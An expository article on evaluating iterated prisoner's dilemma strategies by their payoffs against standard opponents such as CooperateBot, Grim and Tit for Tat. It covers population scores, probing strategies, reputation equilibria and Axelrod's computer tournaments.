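# Judging strategies for the prisoner's dilemma by their play against standard opponents

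## What is being compared, and who are the standard opponents?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually attributed to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners freedom for confessing against the other.

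Researchers have written hundreds of strategies for playing the game repeatedly and have set them against one another to see which earns most. A strategy's score depends on its opponents, so the ranking can change when the list of opponents does. Many lists include very simple players, such as one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and much of the argument over which strategy is "optimal" is about how much those simple players should count.

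### One round, and many

The usual payoffs are those used in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984). Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 (the temptation to defect), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). A game with these moves is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. For repeated play, most authors also require that 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players can't do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating steadily. With these payoffs, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, while steady cooperation earns 3.

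In a single round, if the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is better in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. A player can reach this conclusion from its own payoffs alone, without assuming that the other player is rational.

That reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed while comparing one's own two moves. It fails when the game is repeated, because the opponent's later moves may depend on what one does now. But repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it, because nothing they do there can influence the future. Each can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before, and, as Axelrod explains, the same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

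The usual solution is to leave the end uncertain. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the discount factor, so the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 100 rounds when δ = 0.99. One can also read δ as the weight a player gives to the next round's points relative to this round's, and the mathematics is nearly the same. Suppose the opponent plays Grim, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. A player who always cooperates against Grim has an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The first total is at least as large as the second when δ ≥ 1/2, so always cooperating against Grim does at least as well as always defecting if the chance of another round is at least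 even.

Carrying δ through every calculation is tedious, so many authors let the game run forever and use the long-run average payoff, the limit of the average points per round. This is easy to find for two strategies with finite memory and no randomness, because their moves eventually settle into a repeating cycle and the limit is the average over that cycle. A player whose payoffs run 5, 1, 5, 1 forever has a long-run average of 3. However, no finite opening affects the long-run average, so a strategy that loses badly for fifty rounds and then recovers looks as good as one that never lost. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) defends the idealisation by citing calculations by Kraines and Kraines in which the infinite game closely approximates average payoffs over as few as four or eight rounds.

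A strategy here is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of cooperating, for every possible history of the match. Many well-known strategies depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a different setting, in which two programs play a single round and each receives the other's source code before choosing. A strategy in this setting is a program that maps the opponent's code to one move. Two examples, FairBot and PrudentBot, cooperate only if they can prove certain facts about what the opponent will do.

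### The usual opponents

Six strategies often appear as opponents in the repeated game. Axelrod-Python's *Tournaments*, a documentation page for an open-source library of strategies, lists all six, some under other names: CooperateBot is ALLC, DefectBot is ALLD, Grim is also Grudger, and Pavlov is also win-stay, lose-shift. In the table below, CD means the strategy cooperated last round and its opponent defected. The four columns on the right give the probability that the strategy cooperates next.

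| Strategy | First move | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DefectBot | defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | either, evenly | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Tit for Tat | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

CooperateBot, DefectBot and Random are naive strategies, since nothing the opponent does changes their play. Tit for Tat copies the opponent's previous move. Pavlov repeats its own last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0.

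If neither player makes mistakes, these rules determine the long-run average payoffs. Each row shows what one strategy earns per round against the opponent named in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Random | Tit for Tat | Grim | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
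| Tit for Tat | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pavlov | 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A match against CooperateBot tests whether a strategy can exploit its opponent. Defecting earns 5 points a round, but Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov earn only 3 because they never defect first.

DefectBot tests resistance to exploitation. No strategy can earn more than 1 a round against it, so strategies differ only in how far below 1 they fall. CooperateBot earns 0 a round. Pavlov averages 0.5, because it tries cooperating again after each round of mutual defection.

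Random is a milder version of both tests. Its moves don't depend on what its opponent does, so cooperating with it doesn't make it more likely to cooperate later, and the best reply is to always defect. Grim gets the full 3 points against Random, but somewhat by accident, because it defects permanently after Random's first defection.

Playing against Tit for Tat tests whether a strategy can sustain cooperation and restore it after defecting. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is only one point less in total, and both players cooperate from then on. Grim defects for the rest of the match once its opponent has defected, so the same single defection earns 5 and then at most 1 a round. Playing against Grim therefore tests whether a strategy avoids setting off a permanent punishment.

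Pavlov is the odd one of the six. After someone exploits it, it switches to defection, and if the other player then cooperates to make amends, Pavlov scores 5 and keeps defecting. It cooperates again only after both players defect in the same round. A player who knows this can defect twice and then return to cooperation, scoring 5 and 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation. Even DefectBot averages 3 per round against Pavlov. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Rapoport and Chammah, who identified the strategy early in the history of game theory, called it "simpleton". Its reputation later improved considerably, for reasons to do with errors and evolution.

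Another common opponent is a copy of the strategy being tested. Neill uses it instead of Tit for Tat in a study where players' moves sometimes go wrong by chance. Tit for Tat does badly under those conditions, and choosing a repaired version would make the test depend on the experimenter's taste. Neill expects a strategy that cannot cooperate with its own copy to fail with most other strategies too.

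### Scores in a population, and three meanings of "best"

To get from a table of matches to a single score one needs to know how common each opponent is. A population is a list of opponents with a share for each, the shares adding up to 1. The score of strategy X is

w(X) = Σ f(Y) × w(X | Y),

where the sum runs over all opponents Y, f(Y) is the share of Y in the population, and w(X | Y) is what X earns per round against Y.

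The highest-scoring strategy can depend on how common each opponent is, even if every strategy behaves the same way throughout. In a population of 50% Tit for Tat, 30% CooperateBot and 20% DefectBot, Tit for Tat scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, CooperateBot scores 2.4 and DefectBot scores 2.2. If the first two shares are swapped, so that CooperateBot makes up 50% and Tit for Tat 30%, Tit for Tat still scores 2.6 and CooperateBot 2.4, but DefectBot rises to 3.0 and comes first. In a population of only these three strategies, DefectBot outscores Tit for Tat exactly when CooperateBot is more common than Tit for Tat.

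People who call a strategy "best" may have any of three things in mind, and the example is enough to pull them apart.

They may mean a best response to a particular opponent. The best response to CooperateBot is to defect every time. The best response to Grim, in a long enough game, is never to defect first.

They may mean the highest score in a population, w(X) in the formula above, which is what most tournaments measure, including Axelrod's. This is easily confused with beating one's opponents, but a player can win a match in which both sides earn very little. According to Axelrod-Python, a strategy called Extort-2 ranked second in matches won but eighteenth in average score in a 19-strategy tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012.

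Or they may mean survival when the strategies' shares of the population change. In evolutionary versions of the game, strategies that score well become more common. The usual rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls proportional fitness, multiplies each strategy's share by its own score divided by the population's average score. In the second population above, where DefectBot leads with 3.0, this rule raises DefectBot's share from 20% to about 23% after one generation. But DefectBot grows mostly at the expense of CooperateBot, and its high score depends on exploiting CooperateBot. By the fifth generation, Tit for Tats outnumber CooperateBots and outscore DefectBot. DefectBot, despite having the top score at the start, peaks at about 36% in the seventh generation and then dwindles towards nothing, leaving a population of roughly four-fifths Tit for Tat and one-fifth CooperateBot.

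### Why include naive players at all?

No competent player would submit CooperateBot to a tournament, but there is a classic argument for judging sophisticated strategies by their results against it. The argument comes from a 1987 passage by the game theorist Ken Binmore, which Barasz and colleagues quote. Binmore objected to theories in which a rational player can deal only with opponents who reason as it does. He compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had played correctly too. In his view, "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

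Binmore's standard is easy to meet on its own, since DefectBot exploits CooperateBot perfectly. It becomes demanding only for someone who also wants a strategy to cooperate with opponents who would otherwise retaliate. Binmore himself, as Barasz and colleagues note, rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

Some readers will feel that taking advantage of a trusting partner is a vice, and that a strategy should not earn credit for it. Barasz and colleagues reply that this reaction comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person. They give an example, which they admit is facetious, of someone with a cold who can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into something that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet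 nobody feels bound to return the favour by spreading it. If someone cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. That last point seems right, and it applies to human partners as well, because the payoffs are supposed to include whatever concern a player has for the other side. It leaves open whether real situations with a trusting human partner often have these payoffs.

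Another, less philosophical reason is that naive cooperators can persist in a population without anyone putting them there on purpose. In the evolutionary example, once DefectBot has gone, Tit for Tat and CooperateBot both earn 3 in every match, so selection no longer favours either. Unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance, which Neill considers a danger to a cooperative population and a reason to want strategies that exploit them.

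In the repeated game, a player cannot directly recognise a CooperateBot. As long as both sides keep cooperating, CooperateBot, Tit for Tat, Grim and Pavlov produce the same record, and the only way to tell them apart is to defect.

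## Why does the best strategy depend on the opponents?

A player that may be facing either CooperateBot or Grim can tell them apart only by defecting, but if the opponent is Grim, defecting loses its cooperation for good. The player therefore has to choose a plan before it knows which one it is facing.

Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, use CooperateBot and Grim to argue that no learning strategy can match the best response to both opponents. If a strategy never defects while its opponent keeps cooperating, it earns 3 points a round from CooperateBot, when it could have earned 5. If it does defect at some point, Grim defects in every later round, and the strategy then earns at most 1 point a round, when it could have earned 3. Either way, it loses at least 2 points a round against one of the two. In their version the temptation to defect is worth 4 points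 instead of 5, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a strategy has probability r of ever defecting against an opponent that keeps cooperating. It falls short of the best long-run average by at least 2(1 − r) against CooperateBot and by at least 2r against Grim. Changing r can shift the loss from one match to the other, but the total is always at least 2.

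### How much the future has to count

Axelrod had already proved that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. His proof uses two opponents, Grim and DefectBot. The best response to DefectBot starts by defecting and the best response to Grim starts by cooperating, but a player must choose its first move before it has seen any of its opponent's moves.

Axelrod's pair, DefectBot and Grim, is enough to prove that the best strategy depends on the opponent, but a strategy can play well against both and lose only one point. Tit for Tat loses that point by cooperating with DefectBot once, then defects from then on. It never defects against Grim, so it is a best response to both in long-run average payoff. With CooperateBot and Grim, by contrast, a wrong choice loses 2 points a round for the rest of the match.

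Axelrod contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with chess, where a master can safely assume that the opponent will make the most feared reply, because whatever helps one side hurts the other. A player who makes the same assumption in the prisoner's dilemma expects defection and so defects, and many opponents will then retaliate without end.

The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 determine exactly how high δ has to be. A player who cooperates loses at least 1 point in the current round (getting 0 instead of 1 if the opponent defects, or 3 instead of 5 if it cooperates). At most, this makes the opponent cooperate in all later rounds instead of defecting in all of them. A player who defects in those rounds then gets 5 points instead of 1 in each, an expected total gain of 4δ/(1 − δ), which equals 1 when δ = 1/5. So if δ, the chance of another round, is 1/5 or less, always defecting is a best response to every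 possible opponent. If δ is higher, no strategy is a best response to every opponent, because the best first move depends on the opponent. It is best to defect first against DefectBot, but to cooperate first against an opponent that defects in the first round, then cooperates for ever with anyone who cooperated in that round and defects for ever against anyone who didn't.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

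Grim poses a difficulty because its punishment is permanent. Powers and Shoham note that the difficulty disappears if the opponents are limited to those that respond only to the player's recent moves, or to those that have some chance of making either move after any history. Grim fits neither description, because once it has defected, its own previous defection makes it defect again, whatever the other player does. They also suggest setting a lower standard for the learner by comparing its score only with what it can still earn after its early experiments.

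In a footnote they describe an opponent that lies between Grim and Tit for Tat. It always defects after the other player defects. If the other player then cooperates, it returns to cooperation with some small probability ε in each round. Against this opponent a player who defects once and then cooperates until the opponent relents earns 5 in the first round and 0 in the next 1/ε rounds on average. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 in each of those rounds, so the experiment costs 3/ε − 2 points:

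| Chance of relenting (ε) | Expected cost of one defection |
|---|---|
| 1 (Tit for Tat) | 1 |
| 1/10 | 28 |
| 1/100 | 298 |
| 0 (Grim) | unlimited |

In an endless game, any finite loss disappears from the long-run average, so only Grim does lasting damage. But in a match of a hundred rounds, an opponent that relents one time in a hundred is about as bad as Grim. Powers and Shoham add that the number of observations a player needs to tell such an opponent from DefectBot also grows in proportion to 1/ε.

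### Can one at least rule strategies out?

Even if no strategy is best against every opponent, we may be able to rule some out because other strategies dominate them. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent on the list and better against at least one.

If every opponent on the list is naive, the player's moves have no effect on theirs, so defecting earns more in every round and DefectBot collects more points than any strategy that ever cooperates. Powers and Shoham point out that a learning method that considers only opponents whose play is fixed in advance must therefore always defect, so it earns 1 a round against Tit for Tat, where steady cooperation would earn 3.

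Now allow any opponent at all. Take two strategies, X and Y, that don't randomise and that would play differently against at least one opponent. Find the first round in which their moves differ. Up to that point both have made the same moves and seen the same replies. Say that X now cooperates and Y defects. It is easy to write an opponent that makes those same replies, then cooperates for ever if the player cooperated in that round and defects for ever if the player defected. X earns at least 3 a round from this opponent in the long run, and Y earns at most 1. A second opponent, with the two conditions swapped, gives at least 3 to Y and at most 1 to X. So neither strategy dominates the other, and since X and Y could be any such pair, dominance never rules anything out. (With discounting, the argument holds whenever δ is above 1/2.)

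Every strategy X that doesn't randomise is a best response to some opponent. One such opponent cooperates as long as the player makes exactly the moves that X would make, and defects forever after the first departure. Against it, X earns at least 3 a round, and any strategy that departs from X earns at most 1 a round in the long run. When X is CooperateBot, this opponent is Grim. The same construction works for a strategy that defects only in prime-numbered rounds. When X is DefectBot, the opponent rewards constant defection and punishes any cooperation. That looks perverse, though Barasz and colleagues consider a similar program, TrollBot, for the source-code game. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot.

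These tailor-made opponents also show that the choice of population can decide which strategy scores best. Suppose the opponent tailored to X makes up a share s of the population. X then averages at least 3s a round. Any strategy that departs from X scores at most 1 a round against that opponent and at most 5 against everyone else, for an average of at most s + 5(1 − s). X therefore scores higher whenever s is above 5/7, or about 71%, whatever the rest of the population plays.

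Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a parallel result in a much more general setting, where an agent acts in an unknown environment and receives rewards. If every computable environment is possible, then every policy (a rule for choosing actions) is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in one. The paper is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all these environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If the prior puts enough weight on that environment, AIXI follows the chosen policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. AIXI's best policy therefore depends on the prior, much as the best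 strategy in the prisoner's dilemma depends on the population of opponents.

Almost nobody meets opponents like these, which is a good reason to leave them off the list. But any claim that a strategy is dominant then depends entirely on which opponents were left off, and someone has to defend that choice on other grounds.

Neill agrees that no fixed strategy comes first against every set of opponents, but denies that this makes the word "optimal" useless. He argues that an organism usually doesn't know what opponents it will meet, so it should want the strategy with the best expected performance under that uncertainty, and that one can call a strategy optimal until somebody finds a better one. This seems reasonable, although expected performance still depends on which opponents one considers likely. Neill also suggests that a strategy that isn't fixed might do better by making exploratory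 moves and working out from the replies how its opponent behaves. The CooperateBot/Grim argument shows that exploration can't always succeed, but not how well it does on average.

### A strategy that tests its opponent

A simple exploratory strategy, here called the prober, follows these rules:

- Defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2.
- If the opponent cooperated in both of those rounds, defect for ever.
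- Otherwise cooperate in round 3, and play Tit for Tat from round 4 on.

Round 1 is the provocation and round 2 shows whether the opponent retaliates. If it doesn't, the prober treats it as a CooperateBot. The openings against five opponents go like this:

| Opponent | Prober's first five moves | Opponent's first five moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D C D D D | C C C C C | prober exploits |
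| DefectBot | D C C D D | D D D D D | both defect |
| Tit for Tat | D C C C C | C D C C C | both cooperate |
| Grim | D C C D D | C D D D D | both defect |
| Prober | D C C C C | D C C C C | both cooperate |

The prober cooperates in round 3 because of how Tit for Tat plays. Tit for Tat defects in round 2 in response to the provocation. If the prober copied that defection in round 3, the two would take turns defecting for the rest of the match and average 2.5 each instead of 3.

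The check on the opponent's first move matters when two probers meet. Both defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. If they checked only round 2, each would classify the other as a CooperateBot for cooperating right after a defection, and both would defect for ever and earn 1 a round. With the check, neither makes this mistake, because CooperateBot never opens with a defection, and they settle into cooperation.

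Some published probing strategies get this wrong. The Prober in Axelrod-Python's source code opens with D, C, C and defects forever if the opponent cooperated in rounds 2 and 3. It ignores the opponent's move in round 1, so two copies end up always defecting against each other. Prober 3, which opens with D, C and checks only round 2, has the same fault. It also falls into the alternating pattern with Tit for Tat, because it copies Tit for Tat's retaliation. The library's Detective opens with C, D, C, C and switches to permanent defection only if the opponent cooperated in all four rounds. Two Detectives both defect in round 2, so they play Tit for Tat after the opening and cooperate.

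A more elaborate version, Prober 4, plays a fixed sequence of twenty moves and keeps separate counts of the opponent's retaliatory and provocative defections. If the counts differ by no more than two, it defects for the rest of the game. This rule picks out opponents whose moves don't depend on Prober 4's own. CooperateBot gives counts of 0 and 0, and DefectBot gives 9 and 10. Prober 4 identifies Random about 74% of the time. The simple prober defects permanently against Random only one time in four, when Random cooperates in both of the first two rounds. Prober 4's drawback is that ten of its twenty opening moves are defections.

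### What probing earns in a population

The long-run average payoffs follow from the openings above. Each row again shows what one strategy earns per round against the opponent in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Tit for Tat | Grim | Prober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grim | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
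| Prober | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Let c, d, t, g and p be the shares of the five strategies in the population, in the order of the columns. Then

w(Prober) = 5c + d + 3t + g + 3p

w(Tit for Tat) = 3c + d + 3t + 3g + 3p

and the difference is 2c − 2g. The prober beats Tit for Tat exactly when CooperateBots outnumber Grims. The other three shares drop out altogether. If a population has 10% CooperateBots and 5% Grims, the prober is ahead by 0.1 points a round, and if the percentages are the other way round it is behind by the same amount.

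The condition is stricter for DefectBot. It scores 5c + d + t + g + p, which is 2(c − t − g − p) more than Tit for Tat scores, so it beats Tit for Tat only if CooperateBots outnumber Tit for Tats, Grims and probers combined. In the earlier population of three strategies, where g and p were both zero, CooperateBots had to outnumber only Tit for Tats.

The long-run average leaves out the points lost to the test itself, so consider a match of exactly 100 rounds. The prober scores 498 against CooperateBot and 102 against Grim, while Tit for Tat scores 300 against each. Against each of the other three, the prober scores exactly one point less than Tit for Tat does against the same opponent. The prober is therefore ahead when 198(c − g) is greater than d + t + p. Since d + t + p can't exceed 1, a lead of about half a percentage point for CooperateBots over Grims is always enough.

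In the table, Tit for Tat dominates both CooperateBot and Grim, and the prober dominates DefectBot. If two more opponents are added, none of the five strategies dominates any other. One is Random, against which Grim and DefectBot both average 3, the prober about 2.44 and Tit for Tat 2.25. The other is a suspicious version of Tit for Tat that defects in the first round and then copies. CooperateBot ignores the first defection and earns 3 a round from then on, whereas Tit for Tat retaliates, falls into the alternating pattern and averages 2.5. Grim earns 1. Neither addition is contrived in the way that an opponent whose moves depend on prime numbers is.

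The prober also does badly against Pavlov, which keeps defecting when the prober cooperates to make amends. The match falls into a three-round cycle in which the prober earns 1, 5 and 0, an average of 2, where Tit for Tat would have earned 3. If Pavlovs make up a share v of the opponents, the prober's lead over Tit for Tat becomes 2c − 2g − v, so a Pavlov reduces the lead half as much as a Grim does.

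### When a defection is worth the risk

The same reasoning applies to a single match against an unknown opponent, with probabilities in place of shares. Take δ = 0.99, so that a match lasts 100 rounds on average, and suppose that the opponent is CooperateBot with probability p and Grim otherwise. Steady cooperation then earns 300 points against either, and always defecting earns 500 against CooperateBot and 104 against Grim. Defecting is better when

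500p + 104(1 − p) > 300,

that is, when p > 196/396, or about 49.5%. For any δ of at least 1/2 the threshold is 1 − 1/(2δ). Waiting doesn't help, because a player learns nothing from rounds of mutual cooperation. If defecting is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile in round 1.

At even odds the player should defect, with an expected 302 points. If it knew beforehand which opponent it had, it would expect 400, halfway between 500 and 300. Not knowing lowers its expected score by 98 points, almost a point a round, and it can't find out without losing at least that many on average.

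The result is very different if the alternative to CooperateBot is Tit for Tat. The prober scores 5 + 3δ + 5δ²/(1 − δ) = 498.02 against CooperateBot, which is 198.02 more than steady cooperation would score. Against Tit for Tat, the prober loses 3 + 3δ − 5 = 0.97 by testing. If p is the probability that the opponent is CooperateBot, probing has the higher expected score when 198.02p is greater than 0.97(1 − p), so p needs to be only about 0.5%.

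So if the only other possibility is CooperateBot, a player who is 99% sure of facing Tit for Tat should still probe, but one who is 51% sure of facing Grim should not. The gain from probing CooperateBot is about 204 times the loss from probing Tit for Tat, and almost equal to the loss from probing Grim. Disagreement about whether to probe is therefore mostly about how likely permanent retaliation is. The calculation also assumes that moves are always carried out as intended and that nobody else is watching. If later opponents can see how a player treated CooperateBot, the test may also lower the player's score against them.

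### A small chance of Tit for Tat

Unlikely opponents can matter even in a match of known length, where backward induction implies that two rational players will defect in every round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of such a match. They explain this with a model in which one player, Column, thinks the other, Row, is probably an ordinary rational player but has a small probability q of being able to play only Tit for Tat.

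An easier case shows why this could matter. Suppose that Row is either Tit for Tat or DefectBot, with n rounds to go. Column can test which it is by cooperating in the first round. If Row is DefectBot, Column loses 1 point by doing so. If Row is Tit for Tat, Column can keep cooperating until the last round and defect there, which earns 2(n − 1) points more than defecting throughout. If the probability q that Row is Tit for Tat is 1%, the test raises Column's expected score when there are 51 or more rounds to go.

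Unlike DefectBot, a rational Row can see what Column hopes for, and it may do well to pose as Tit for Tat. Kreps and colleagues work out what follows in any sequential equilibrium, in which each player's move is optimal at every point given its beliefs, and the players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever they can. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If Row ever makes a move that Tit for Tat wouldn't make, both players know that Row is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect to the end.
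2. Column always has the option of cooperating until Row first defects without provocation, and defecting from then on. This risks one sucker's payoff against an ordinary Row and earns steady cooperation from Tit for Tat. Column can therefore expect a gain over mutual defection that grows with q times the number of rounds left, minus a fixed amount.
3. If Row plays Tit for Tat, its total stays within a fixed distance of Column's, since it answers each defection with one of its own. So posing as Tit for Tat also becomes more valuable to Row the more rounds are left.
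4. By exploiting Column, Row gains at most one temptation payoff, and then gets only mutual defection. Far enough from the end, posing is worth more.

Kreps and colleagues show that Row plays exactly like Tit for Tat while more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain, where a is the temptation payoff and b the sucker's payoff, on a scale where mutual defection is 0 and mutual cooperation is 1. The payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 give a = 2 and b = −½, so the threshold is 6/q + 2 rounds, which is 62 when q is 10% and 602 when q is 1%.

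Column may still defect now and then, but each defection leaves it somewhat worse off, so it can't do so often. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q, not on the length of the match. For q = 1%, the limit is about 3,200 rounds, whether the match lasts ten thousand rounds or a million. In equilibria where neither player could be made better off without hurting the other, nobody defects until about 600 rounds from the end.

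With q at 1%, the theorem allows defection in every round of a 200-round match, so it guarantees little cooperation in a match of ordinary length. But Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. In their example, Column is certain of facing Tit for Tat, and the bound allows defection in the last ten rounds, although one should expect it only in the very last. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in an experiment and report that it appears to predict play well.

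Row still poses as Tit for Tat even if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row hopes to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived, because both earn more that way.

The outcome depends on which unlikely opponent the players have in mind. Kreps and colleagues also consider a version in which each player sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Some equilibria then include long cooperation, but in others cooperation never starts. If only one player has this doubt, both defect in every round. By contrast, a small chance that the opponent plays Tit for Tat produces cooperation in every equilibrium of a long enough match, even if only one player has the doubt.

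## What did the computer tournaments show about the list of entrants?

Whether a player should probe depends on which opponents it is likely to meet, and theory doesn't specify them. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod assembled a list of opponents by inviting researchers, most of whom had published on game theory, to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and Random, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the average scores more stable. He ranked the programs by points, so an entry could win the tournament without outscoring any opponent in a match.

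Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program in the field and had the highest average score, 504 points a match. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod's explanation began with niceness. He called a program nice if it never defected first, ignoring defections in the last couple of rounds because everyone knew when a match would end. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

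A program called Joss shows how the others lost points. It plays Tit for Tat, except that it defects 10% of the time after its opponent cooperates. In one match against Tit for Tat, it first did this in round 6. Tit for Tat retaliated in round 7, Joss retaliated for that in round 8, and the two took turns defecting until round 25, when Joss made another unprovoked defection. From then on, both defected in every round. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, but two Tit for Tats playing each other would have earned 600 each.

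### How two losing programs decided the first tournament

The nice programs earned about 600 points from one another, so their ranking depended on their matches against the other seven opponents. Two of these, Graaskamp and Downing (most entries went by their authors' names), largely determined that ranking, and Axelrod called them kingmakers. Graaskamp finished ninth and Downing tenth.

Downing continually updates its estimates of how often its opponent cooperates after each of its own two moves, then makes the move that should earn the most in the long run if those estimates are right. Both estimates start at one half, which amounts to assuming that the opponent doesn't respond to Downing's moves, so Downing opens with two defections. This does little harm against Tit for Tat, which retaliates. Downing's estimate of cooperation after a defection drops to zero, and both programs cooperate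 from round 4 onwards, earning 597 points each. Grim, entered as Friedman, also retaliates but never stops, and it earned 207 points. Among the nice programs, only Tit for Tat and the entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi scored more than 309 points against Downing.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint the scores of every match. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) From those scores one can work out what the eight nice programs would have averaged without the kingmakers:

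| Program | Actual average | Without Downing | Without Downing and Graaskamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 498 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 493 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 509 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 494 | 503 |
| Shubik | 481 | 496 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 498 | 511 |
| Friedman (Grim) | 473 | 493 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 492 | 506 |

If Downing had not been entered, Nydegger would have won. If Graaskamp had been missing too, Tit for Tat would have come last of the eight. Its poor matches would then have counted for more, especially the one against Random, where it scored 441 points. Grim scored 598 against the same opponent.

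Nobody entered a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, so Random was the only naive player in the field. Adding five CooperateBots would have moved Downing from tenth place to first, with an average of 543 points to Tit for Tat's 528, though Tit for Tat would still have won with four. Downing would have defected against each CooperateBot for the whole match, because its first defection would be met with cooperation and nothing later would give it a reason to cooperate. It would have scored 1,000 points in each of these matches, compared with 600 for Tit for Tat.

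Axelrod pointed out three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to all the entrants as a sample submission. Another, Look Ahead, used methods from chess programs and had won a preliminary tournament in which Tit for Tat came second. The third was a version of Downing that, unlike the original, started by assuming that opponents respond to what it does. According to Axelrod, it would have won by a large margin.

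Tit for Tat was only the best of the submitted programs, even against this particular field. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive and not forgiving enough. That was good advice for the field he had, but the next entrants could read it and adapt their programs to it.

### The second tournament

In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reports a second tournament with 62 entrants, who could use the results of the first to design their programs. He recruited most of them through announcements in computer magazines, and they ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors in eight subjects. He drew the match lengths at random so that programs couldn't exploit a known last round. Matches averaged 151 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would score an average of 453 points each.

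Tit for Tat won again, with 434.7 points against 433.9 for the runner-up. Only Anatol Rapoport entered Tit for Tat, though anyone could have. Tit for Two Tats, which the biologist John Maynard Smith submitted, came 24th. Two people each entered a revised version of Downing, and both versions finished in the bottom half.

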